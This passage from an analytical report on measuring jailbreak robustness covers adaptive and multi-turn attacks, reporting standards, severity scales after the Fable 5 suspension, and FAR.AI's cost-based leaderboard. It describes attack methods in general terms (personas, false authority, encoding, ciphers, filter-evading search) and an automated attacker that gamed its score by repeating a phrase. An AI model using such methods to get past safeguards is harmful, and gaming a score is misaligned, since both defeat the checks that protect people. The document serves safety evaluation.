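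On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario and the search ran only once. Among the three individuals who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two. Most submissions failed. With GPT-5 Mini behind a defence that repeats the user's request, only 0.2% to 0.3% succeeded, but participants still beat the challenge.

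These results show that a near-zero success rate for static attacks is very weak evidence of robustness, but not that every defence is useless. PIGuard held up better than the other filters. Nasr and colleagues also left out designs in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted material, because their attacks would have failed by design in most of the chosen scenarios. They tested each defence mainly on its own, whereas a flagship chatbot has several layers of defence. They set out to learn whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take.

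### New attacks and repeated attempts

The adaptive search had another advantage over the static template because it could make up to 800 queries. Some of the difference between the columns may therefore come from retrying rather than adapting.

An earlier government test, described in CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), measured the two effects separately on an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each AgentDojo scenario, the agent works on a legitimate task and comes across text that tries to redirect it to a malicious one. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks on a random sample of office tasks and tested them on office tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. AgentDojo counts one attempt per scenario, so retrying doesn't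 explain this rise. The new attacks also worked in three other environments, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need to know the details of the setting.

To measure the second effect, CAISI made 25 attempts at each of five malicious tasks. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. As with the repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the rise was smaller than it would have been if every task had been equally hard.

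Both effects were large, and a test can include one without the other. CAISI would have learned more about the existing attack by repeating it 25 times, but repetition would not have produced the new one.

### One message or a conversation

A test can also leave out a well-known kind of attack. The security vendor Cisco compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports that single-turn success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91%, and multi-turn rates from 7.89% to 88.30%. The models also ranked differently under the two kinds of attack.

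| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Amazon's Nova 2 Lite rose from twelfth place on single-turn attacks to first on multi-turn attacks. Each model faced fewer than 500 multi-turn attacks on average, so Nova's lead over Claude Opus 4.5 could be due to chance, but its rise from twelfth place is too large for that. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were almost level on single-turn attacks, so a buyer who saw only those results could not have known that the two models were far apart on multi-turn attacks.

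The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conversation, because the two tests used different sets of prompts. Conversation alone is unlikely to explain why all three Amazon models did so much better in the multi-turn test. Conley and Chang chose many prompts for their difficulty, tested the models without the filters that a finished product might have, and did not recheck the success labels in their data. Cisco also sells a product, AI Defense, which it mentions in a summary concluding that protection has to move outside the model. Still, a preference for high success rates wouldn't explain why some models improved, and the change in the models' ranking is good evidence that results from one kind of attack are a poor guide to results from another.

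Gray Swan's chemical benchmark includes both single-turn and multi-turn attacks, so it avoids this particular gap.

### Using a taxonomy to find gaps

Testers can look for such gaps before an attacker does by listing the known kinds of attack and checking which ones a test contains. The taxonomy that Maple and colleagues built for MLCommons in February 2026 makes this possible for single-turn jailbreaks. It divides them into tiers, the first for benchmark results and the others for wider research. It explicitly excludes other attacks, including multi-turn attacks, instructions hidden in outside material, and tampering with training, so a developer whose system did well in every category would still need other tests.

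In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) at the security vendor Palo Alto Networks used a language model to extract attacks from 932 papers and sorted them into a grid of 24 cells. The four rows are the attacker's aims, such as harmful output or stolen information, and the six columns are the layers of defence that an attack gets around. Three leading benchmarks (HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo) covered at most six cells, or 25%.

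For a reader concerned with chemical weapons, that figure makes coverage look worse than it is. The cells vary greatly in size. The six covered ones contain about four-fifths of the taxonomy's 507 entries, and four of the others are empty. But a benchmark counts as covering a cell if it includes any attack of that type, and HarmBench has only 18 attack methods for four cells that contain 364 entries.

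A taxonomy can't list attacks that nobody has invented. Iyer and colleagues estimate that about a fifth of newly reported attacks extend their taxonomy, though they caution that errors in the automated extraction may affect this figure. A test that covered every entry today would probably have gaps within a year.

### What a report on adaptive testing should state

The result of an adaptive test depends on the attackers, so a success rate means little without a description of them. UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* turns five principles into a step-by-step plan for testing safeguards. UK AISI also provides a template of questions for developers to answer. The studies above suggest seven things a report should state.

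| Item | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Whether attackers saw only the replies, or also the model's word probabilities or its weights | One of FAR.AI's attacks needed only an ordinary message, but another needed to write the start of the model's reply |
| Knowledge | What attackers knew about the safeguards | Full knowledge of MELON raised the search's success rate on one model from 76% to 95% |
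| Skill | Who the attackers were and what experience they had | Of three people who tried all 29 scenarios, only one did better than the automated search |
| Time | How long they worked | FAR.AI's three attacks took between 15 and 150 minutes |
| Budget | How many attempts, and how much money and computing power, they had | In CAISI's test, 25 attempts raised the success rate from 57% to 80% |
| Stopping rule | When testing would end, decided in advance | A team that stops at its first success can't tell how many more it would have found |
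| Attacks held back | Which attacks the developer has not seen | A developer can block the exact prompts it sees and leave the underlying weakness in place |

The last item matters most when testers return to a repaired system. If the developer has seen every attack, a good retest result may show only that the developer blocked those attacks. CAISI avoided a similar problem by trying its new attacks on tasks it hadn't used to develop them. Athalye and colleagues add that when a defence changes after a test, attackers have to adapt to the changed version.

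Testers should also describe what didn't work. Tramèr and colleagues complain that papers usually present only the final, successful attack, so later testers can't learn how somebody found it or which ideas failed. An adequate summary could be short, as in this invented example: "Six testers, two of them chemists, attacked the production system for 300 hours. They knew which filters were running but saw only the replies. They stopped when the time ran out, after finding two jailbreaks, and kept 40 attacks back for the retest."

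### Can anyone repeat an adaptive test?

A developer might object that adaptive testing isn't really measurement. Two teams will find different attacks, and the same team can't repeat its own test because it remembers what it learned the first time. If one team breaks model X and another fails to break model Y, Y may be safer, or the second team may have been less skilled. Almost any system has some weakness, so finding one may tell us very little.

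The objection is right about comparisons. Finding out which of two models is more robust, or whether an update has made a model worse, requires the same test for both, and a static benchmark provides it. But such a comparison doesn't show that the remaining risk is acceptable. One discovered jailbreak is enough to refute the claim that a safeguard stops attackers of a given kind, and attackers can share it. A failed search for jailbreaks is also evidence, though Nasr and colleagues say that the most a test can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A failed search is more reassuring if the attackers tried hard, which is another reason to report the seven items.

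The simplest way to make adaptive tests easier to repeat is to give every system the same attacker and the same budget. *ACEA* (2026) runs one automated attacker for thirty rounds against each pairing of a defence with a target model, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes FAR.AI's test of four models under identical conditions. But the rules that make a test uniform can also exclude important attacks. *AgentSecBench* (2026) fixes the attack budget so that its results are comparable, and leaves out adaptive multi-turn attackers. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) studies how to choose from a fixed library of attacks when attempts are limited. Such a scheduler can respond to the target, but it can't produce an attack that isn't in the library. Athalye and colleagues object to artificial limits on an attacker's computing power, since a defence that takes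 ten times as long to break is, in their view, no more robust. Their objection applies if readers assume that real attackers face the same limit, but it is weaker if testers use the limit only to compare systems and report results at several budgets.

Tests with private attack sets, such as Gray Swan's, are also repeatable, but a fixed set becomes outdated as attackers invent new methods. Adding attacks from each new contest keeps a set current, but this year's score isn't comparable with last year's unless the testers also run the new attacks on the older models.

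Automated attackers come closest to being both adaptive and repeatable. Nasr and colleagues' search shows that adaptive attacks can now be partly automated, which Tramèr and colleagues insisted in 2020 was impossible, and more capable language models have appeared since the search was run. But one of Nasr and colleagues' attackers learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which proved nothing about the defence. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), an automated attacker's prompts became 37% to 39% less varied over 12 rounds, although its success rate stayed above the starting level. Part of the drop in variety reflected changes in prompt length. Even so, an attacker that keeps reusing what has worked can have a high success rate and still miss whole kinds of attack.

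It therefore makes sense to run an automated attacker first and bring in people if it fails. In the 29 scenarios that Nasr and colleagues compared, the automated attacker broke 20, so people would have been needed only for the other nine, all of which they broke.

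## Why failures cannot be counted as equal

The fifth premise is that failures are about equally harmful. Success rates alone can't show whether that is true. On Gray Swan's chemical benchmark, attacks succeeded against GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time, about a quarter of the 5.7% rate for Gemini 4 Neon. If the successful attacks on GPT-6.2 Astra were on average four times as harmful, the two models would carry about the same risk per attempt.

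### Expected harm

Residual risk is a total over all attempts. The expected harm of a single attempt is a similar sum over kinds of failure:

Expected harm per attempt = Σₖ pₖ × hₖ

Here pₖ is the chance that an attempt ends in a failure of kind k, and hₖ is the average harm that such a failure causes.

Take two invented systems, Leaky and Tight. Leaky fails on 2% of attempts, and each failure does one unit of harm, about as much as a rude joke. Tight fails on only 0.1% of attempts, and 999 in 1,000 of its failures are just as trivial. The remaining one in 1,000 gives a capable attacker the missing step towards a mass poisoning, with a harm of a million units. A million attempts on each system would produce, on average:

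| System | Failures | Harm from trivial failures | Harm from catastrophic failures | Expected harm per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Tight | 1,000 | 999 | 1,000,000 | about 1 |

Tight fails one-twentieth as often as Leaky but carries 50 times the risk. The figure of a million units is arbitrary, but Tight is the riskier system as long as the catastrophe is more than about 19,000 times as harmful as the joke.

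### When a few events carry most of the harm

Expected harm is the right quantity to compare, but it is very hard to estimate for a system like Tight. Suppose testers make 100,000 attempts on each system. On Leaky they will see about 2,000 failures, and their estimate of expected harm will usually be within 4% of the truth. On Tight they will see about 100 failures, and there is a 90% chance that none of them is catastrophic. They would then estimate the expected harm at about 0.001 per attempt, a thousandth of the true figure. If one catastrophic failure occurs, their estimate will be about 10, which is ten times too high. This test cannot give an estimate close to the truth for Tight, because the expected number of catastrophic failures is 0.1 and testers can only observe a whole number. To get reliably within 20%, they would need to see about 100 catastrophic failures, which would take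 about 100 million attempts.

More attempts don't show how severe a failure would be, because a test ends with the system's reply and the harm depends on what somebody would later do with it. If the true harm of a catastrophe is ten million units instead of one million, Tight's risk rises almost tenfold and Leaky's doesn't change. The worst cases also provide little history from which to estimate severity. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, offers nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack may occur, so the harm from such an attack still has to be forecast.

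Those forecasts can also be too high. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė (2025) argues that capability measurements alone cannot show what risk a model poses, and gives historical examples of intensively studied capabilities that never became practical threats. Lukošiūtė proposes analysing operational factors and likely impact alongside technical ability.

### Uplift

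Severity also depends on uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with the system than with the tools already available. If a search engine would have given the same answer in a minute, the failure adds little risk, however alarming the reply looks.

Researchers can measure uplift with a randomised trial in which one group attempts a task with the model and another with existing tools, such as internet search. The result depends on which tools the second group gets. A model may offer considerable uplift over a search engine but none over last year's chatbot. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit backed by the large AI developers, described this "baselining challenge" as an open question in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025).

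### Whether jailbreaks make answers worse

A jailbreak might also reduce uplift by degrading the reply. A model that has to decode a cipher or play an elaborate role has less capacity left for the chemistry. If jailbroken replies were usually poor, a success rate would overstate the danger.

Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. One way to express it is as a share of the model's normal accuracy:

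Jailbreak tax = (accuracy without jailbreak − accuracy with jailbreak) / accuracy without jailbreak

Kristina Nikolić and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2025, tested eight attacks on versions of Llama 3.1 and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found almost no tax for some attacks and a tax of more than 90% for others, especially those in which another language model rewrites the request.

Newer models lose much less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested them on multiple-choice questions from five biology and science benchmarks. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked real safeguards. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest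 model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it could reason at length before answering.

Much of the difference comes from ciphers, which 19 of the 28 jailbreaks use. Haiku often couldn't decode the question, so it couldn't answer it. The loss also varied by type of task. Across all the models, it was 12.0% on the benchmark that relied most on recall and 21.8% on the one that needed the most reasoning. In a preliminary experiment, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% on a task that required it to act in several steps.

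But an attacker can choose a method with a lower tax than average. Zhu and colleagues also tested Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that searches for text that gets a request past the filters. It evaded Anthropic's production filter on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts, depending on the model, and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Versions that were better at evading the filter didn't degrade the answers any further.

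The study is limited because it covers one developer's models and uses harmless questions as a stand-in for harmful ones, and most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's filters. Multiple-choice scores also understate the loss, since a model guessing among four options would still get a quarter right. For a model that normally scores 85%, losing 7.7% of that score means dropping to about 78%, which removes about 11% of its margin over guessing. Even then, the model keeps most of its ability. Anthropic's own researchers produced this finding, which is inconvenient for the company because it removes a reason for thinking that breaks are mostly harmless. The researchers recommend that developers stop relying on degraded answers when arguing that a model is safe.

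If a developer's attack success rate stays at 1.4% from one model generation to the next, each successful attack may still do more harm, because the new model is more capable and loses less of that capability when jailbroken. On every benchmark, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 outscored the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak.

### The Fable 5 suspension

In June 2026, a dispute about the severity of one jailbreak took a leading model offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of Mythos, its model with advanced cyber capabilities. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that within days US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5 and apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers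 used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, also traced the export restrictions to the Amazon finding.

On Friday 12 June, the US government barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. CNAS describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model.

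The administration said a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported the jailbreak. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic had refused to fix it, according to a Tom's Hardware headline cited in *Fable 5 is back the government in the loop* (2026). Anthropic called the finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said it had received only "verbal evidence". A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at Anthropic who said the technique was relatively simple, could be reproduced with other models and did not reveal a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. She told Axios that the reaction in Washington seemed far out of proportion to the report's contents.

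On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for selected government organisations, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in the talks, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The fix was a single filter for the technique Amazon had reported, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, and CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the controls ended. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that the new filter also rejects a larger number of harmless programming tasks. Fable 5's safeguards held when FAR.AI tested four models in July for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

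This dispute was mainly about uplift, so knowing how often the technique worked would not have resolved it. Anthropic's best evidence came from its own tests. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), from a security newsletter, reports that in those tests several less capable models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the same demonstrations. If so, the outputs in Amazon's report gave an attacker very little new. But the tests covered only those outputs, and the same technique might have made Fable 5 produce something that Haiku could not.

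Anthropic's description of the outputs as routine defensive work is also open to question, because the technique reportedly got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and to write code that exploits them. Under the filter categories that Anthropic published after the redeployment, finding a vulnerability is low-risk if other models can already find it, but writing exploits is high-risk with no such exception. On the public evidence, Anthropic's case that the jailbreak added little is still stronger than the government's case that it was grave, mainly because the government published so little of its reasoning.

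### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic responded with a proposal for grading such findings. It published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale shortly after Fable 5 returned, as Mitchell reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (2026) on 3 July. The model for it is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Anthropic scores each jailbreak on four axes:

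| Axis | What it measures | What lowers or raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Zero if it adds nothing; 4 if it produces expert-level output, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on | Zero if it works on a single vulnerability |
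| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill with language models it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | Higher if the model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential; full marks if it is public |

Poor output lowers capability gain, or uplift. If only some replies work and an expert has to pick them out, the attacker is still supplying the judgement that the model was supposed to replace. The score therefore counts the jailbreak tax, the loss of output quality caused by a jailbreak, under capability gain.

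The four scores add up to a provisional level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, even if the technique is public and anybody can use it.

Assessors may then raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique has already exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer has no quick fix, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with other unfixed ones. The rule prevents a developer from accepting the four scores and then arguing for a lower level, though the developer can still dispute the scores themselves.

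The formula for expected harm multiplies its factors, and adding their logarithms is equivalent, since log(a × b) = log a + log b. If an extra point on any axis always tripled the risk, the sum of the scores would rank jailbreaks correctly. But a point of discoverability may not raise the risk as much as a point of capability gain. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4. A secret technique that gives experts a dangerous new ability might score 4, 2, 1 and 0, and a public trick that barely improves on existing tools might score 1, 1, 1 and 4. Both total 7, although many people would worry far more about the secret technique. The rule about zero capability gain is also necessary because zero uplift makes the expected harm zero, while adding a zero to the other three scores leaves their total unchanged.

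### Log4Shell, then and now

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw found in widely used Java software and made public in December 2021. If somebody had jailbroken a model at that time and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. If somebody gets the same output from a jailbroken model today, the gain is zero and the finding is CJS-0, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

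A severity level needs a date because a jailbreak's severity can change over time. As public tools improve, an old jailbreak adds less to what people can already do, but it may become easier to discover because more people have heard of it. A success rate would count the jailbreak the same way before and after these changes.

Because severity is measured against a moving baseline, it can fall while the world becomes more dangerous. Suppose a careless company releases a model that helps anybody write a dangerous exploit. Jailbreaks of other developers' models would then provide no capability gain for that exploit, so their severity would drop to zero. That is reasonable if the question is how much harm one developer could prevent by fixing one jailbreak, but a series of CJS-0 findings would not show that the total risk from AI-assisted attacks was low.

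### Other proposals

CNAS recommends four axes of its own: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Three roughly match breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth, depth, is whether a jailbreak works for a single reply, throughout a conversation or over a long task the model carries out by itself. The 40% loss that Zhu and colleagues saw on a multi-step task suggests that depth deserves separate attention, because a jailbreak that works well for one answer may be much less useful for a whole operation. CNAS doesn't add its axes into a total. It wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and match the government's response to the result.

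In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum also proposed a CVSS-style rating. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, describes it as grading jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which correspond to three of the axes in Anthropic's draft. The clearest change is that an industry association now sponsors a jailbreak rating, not just the company whose model had been suspended. The Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

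### Is a severity score just another single number?

A critic might say that a CJS level repeats the mistake it was meant to correct, by combining four different things into one figure. The history of CVSS supports the criticism. Resilient Cyber recounts that security teams spent years deciding what to fix first from CVSS scores alone, and cites research that found this no better than choosing at random. The US government no longer bases its own repair deadlines on CVSS. A CVSS score leaves out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and what the affected machine does. Jailbreak scores could fail in the same way, because a technique harmless against a customer-service chatbot may be dangerous against a model that controls a company's servers.

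A CJS severity level rates one finding, not the whole system. Someone who disputes the level can reproduce the jailbreak and compare it with existing tools. An attack success rate of 1.4% summarizes thousands of attempts and suggests how millions more would turn out. In the formula for expected harm, a severity level is a rough estimate of one hₖ, whereas a success rate used as a safety claim replaces the entire sum.

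This reply works only while people use the levels to rate single findings. A developer could easily announce that it has no open jailbreaks above CJS-2, which would again be a claim about the system. That claim would depend on how hard anyone had looked for jailbreaks, just as a clean test result does.

Levels are also hard to convert into expected harm because "several times more serious" is not a specific number. Suppose that, in every thousand attempts, system X has ten breaks at CJS-1 and system Y has one at CJS-3. If each level is three times as serious as the one below, a CJS-3 break counts as nine CJS-1 breaks, and X is slightly riskier. With a factor of five, it counts as 25, and Y is much riskier. Testers would do better to publish the number of breaks at each level and let readers apply their own weights. For Gray Swan's benchmark, that would show whether most of the 14 breaks in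 every thousand attempts are trivial or grave.

### Who assigns the score

The companies drafting these scales also have an interest in the scores. Anthropic had just spent weeks arguing that a jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, and its draft makes that finding sufficient for the lowest level. This doesn't show bad faith, since uplift was an established idea long before the dispute and any sensible scale would include it. But under this rule, whether an assessor scores capability gain as zero or one can determine the level, and the developer usually knows the most about the model.

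People who report jailbreaks already complain about this imbalance. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave draws on experience at FAR.AI, which tests models for many of the large developers before release. The developers listen, but they dispute how severe the findings are, set their own timetables for fixes and don't promise to act on a finding. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies being assessed will lack credibility, and would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards. Its author also has an interest in that recommendation, as a founding member of OWASP's competing project.

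The developers do not always have the same interests. Amazon, whose researchers reported the Fable 5 jailbreak, is also helping Anthropic draft the scale. A government agency would be free of commercial interest, but in June the government was a party to the dispute. Whoever does the scoring could make it easier to check by publishing the four separate scores and naming the tools used as the baseline. An outside expert could then run those tools on the same task and see whether the capability gain was really zero.

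## Measuring robustness by what an attack costs

An attack success rate does not measure how much work each attempt takes. If every attempt on GPT-6.2 Astra had the same 1.4% chance of success, an attacker would need about 71 attempts on average to get one harmful answer. At an assumed price of two cents per attempt, that answer would cost $1.42. If a specialist had to spend a day preparing each attempt, getting one would take more than three months of skilled work.

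Computer security has long measured protection by the effort needed to break it. Trying every possible key will eventually break almost any cipher, so cryptographers estimate how much computing the search would take and call this the work factor. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, apply the idea to jailbreaks. They imagine two models given the same harmful request, one that complies on the first attempt and one that complies on the tenth. If ten attempts are allowed, both have an attack success rate of 100%, although the second takes ten times as much effort to break. In their view, developers should aim to make attacks take too much effort for realistic attackers, rather than make them impossible.

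### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) put dollar figures on this effort. The researchers looked for universal jailbreaks, which they define as attacks that succeed on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. It makes sense to count these rather than single harmful answers, because serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). An attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each exchange would make slow progress.

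The team assembled its attacks from 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums:

- 23 carry the harmful request, for example as the missing part of an invented technical manual that the model has to complete
- 21 add pressure, such as a persona or a false claim of authority
- 17 transform the request, for example by encoding it or turning the text into an image
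- 6 are fixed follow-up messages, such as a request for more detail

These blocks form more than 100 million valid combinations. The team drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500. The team had 360 harmful requests for testing, 72 in each domain. To save money, it first tried all 1,500 combinations on eight requests per domain and dropped those that succeeded on fewer than half. It tried the rest on 24 new requests with the same pass mark, then used all 72 only for those that passed again.

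| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Average cost of finding one at random | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | more than about $14,000 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | more than about $14,000 | 0 |

Someone picking combinations at random would have to test about 16 on average to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, and about 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The red-teamer's combinations worked so often that testing one or two would usually be enough for Grok, and two or three for Gemini. Random search therefore greatly overstates how many combinations a skilled attacker would need to test. It is a better guide to where a system is weak, because ranking the ten model-domain pairs (two models, five domains) by success rate gave nearly the same order for random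 and expert attacks (a rank correlation of 0.93).

The totals also don't show how Grok changed between versions. The red-teamer's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, the newer model had about as many as the older one or more, and random search found more overall. A biosecurity specialist and a network administrator could therefore disagree about whether the update made Grok safer.

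### From attempts to dollars

The $58 and $278 are simple averages, the money spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. FAR.AI therefore spent roughly $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A real attacker would stop at the first success, so Timm and colleagues also estimate what that person would spend. Their attacker tests a combination on eight requests, discards it if fewer than four succeed, and otherwise continues to 103 requests to confirm that it is universal. The number 103 comes from a standard calculation of how large a sample is needed to tell a true success rate of 85% from one of 75%. In simplified notation:

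Cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (n / W) × R

- c is the average price of one attempt.
- s is the share of combinations that pass the first screen, so the square brackets give the average number of attempts per combination.
- n is the number of combinations in the pool and W is the number expected to pass both stages, so n / W is how many the attacker must work through.
- R corrects for near-duplicates. It is 1 if the successful combinations share no distinctive building blocks, and rises as they come to resemble each other.

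Suppose each attempt costs two cents, R is 2, and of 1,000 combinations, 5% pass the screen and 20 would pass both stages. The attacker makes an average of 12.75 attempts per combination and works through 50 combinations, which would cost $12.75. Doubling this for the near-duplicates gives $25.50.

The estimated cost depends heavily on how the attacker searches. For chemical weapons on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the formula gives $307 with the first screen and $3,300 without it. The estimate also depends on whether it comes from the formula or the simple average. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls cyber Grok's weakest domain, with an average cost of $24. But by the formula, a cyber jailbreak for Grok costs $206, more than one in any other domain where the search succeeded. Timm and colleagues varied the formula's settings and found that the models' order stayed the same. The dollar figures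 are therefore better for ranking models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

They also cover only the price of queries. FAR.AI had already built the toolkit, and the formula omits that work and the risk that the developer suspends the attacker's account.

### What a search that finds nothing can show

When no attack succeeds, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost, so Timm and colleagues use the rule of three and replace W with 3. Finding zero universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations is compatible with a true share of up to 0.3%, which means an attacker would have to try at least 333 combinations on average to find one. In a pool of 100 million combinations, 0.3% would be 300,000 working jailbreaks.

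The resulting lower bound is about $14,200 for every domain on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Random search found nothing in any of these cases, so the identical figures reflect the size of the test and don't show that the four models are equally well defended in biology. Timm and colleagues state with 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least this much if a universal jailbreak exists. This is too strong, because the rule of three gives a lower bound on the average cost, and a lucky attacker could succeed on the first try.

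Another reason for caution is that the published bound is the same whether or not the attacker screens combinations first, although screening makes a large difference wherever the search succeeded. If almost every combination fails after eight attempts, the formula implies a bound of about $1,100 for an attacker who screens. That would still exceed the estimates for Grok and Gemini in every domain where the search succeeded, but the gap would be much smaller than in the headline figures.

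Errors by the automated judge make all four models look somewhat safer than they are. When Timm and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels on 600 replies, it missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of the failed ones as successes. At those rates, an attack would have to succeed on about 98% of requests for the judge to record 75%. In biology the judge missed a third of the successes, so even an attack that always worked would score about 67% on average and usually fall short of the threshold.

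The judge's errors probably don't fully explain why the search found no biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The estimate of how often the judge misses successful biology replies rests on only 60 such replies, and the same judge recorded ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3. The developers' systems also blocked more than 80% of undisguised biological requests to both models before the model wrote anything, which suggests a real defence. Still, the zeros for biology are weaker evidence than the zeros for cyber, where the judge missed only 11.4% of successful replies.

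The larger gap in the test is that it excludes adaptive attacks, because running them against every model and request would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks stop making progress. The bound for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore does not account for the attacks most likely to break them.

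FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards takes account of these limits. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered combination of the building blocks reliably gets usable help in any of the five domains. Developers can achieve this with publicly described defences that others already use. Failing is therefore strong evidence that a developer has neglected available protection, but passing is much weaker evidence that the model is secure, and FAR.AI doesn't offer a pass as a certificate of security.

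### Risk-compute curves

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure cost in arithmetic operations, which don't depend on a company's prices or the attacker's hardware. One pass of text through a model takes roughly 2 × N × L operations, where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal values) and L is the number of tokens. They add up the operations used by the target model, by any second model that writes the attacks, and by the judge. The result is a risk-compute curve, which they build as follows:

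1. Attack every request in a test set for up to λ steps, stopping early on any request that succeeds.
2. Record the share of requests broken (the risk) and the average number of operations spent per request (the compute).
3. Repeat with higher limits, up to ten steps, and plot risk against compute.

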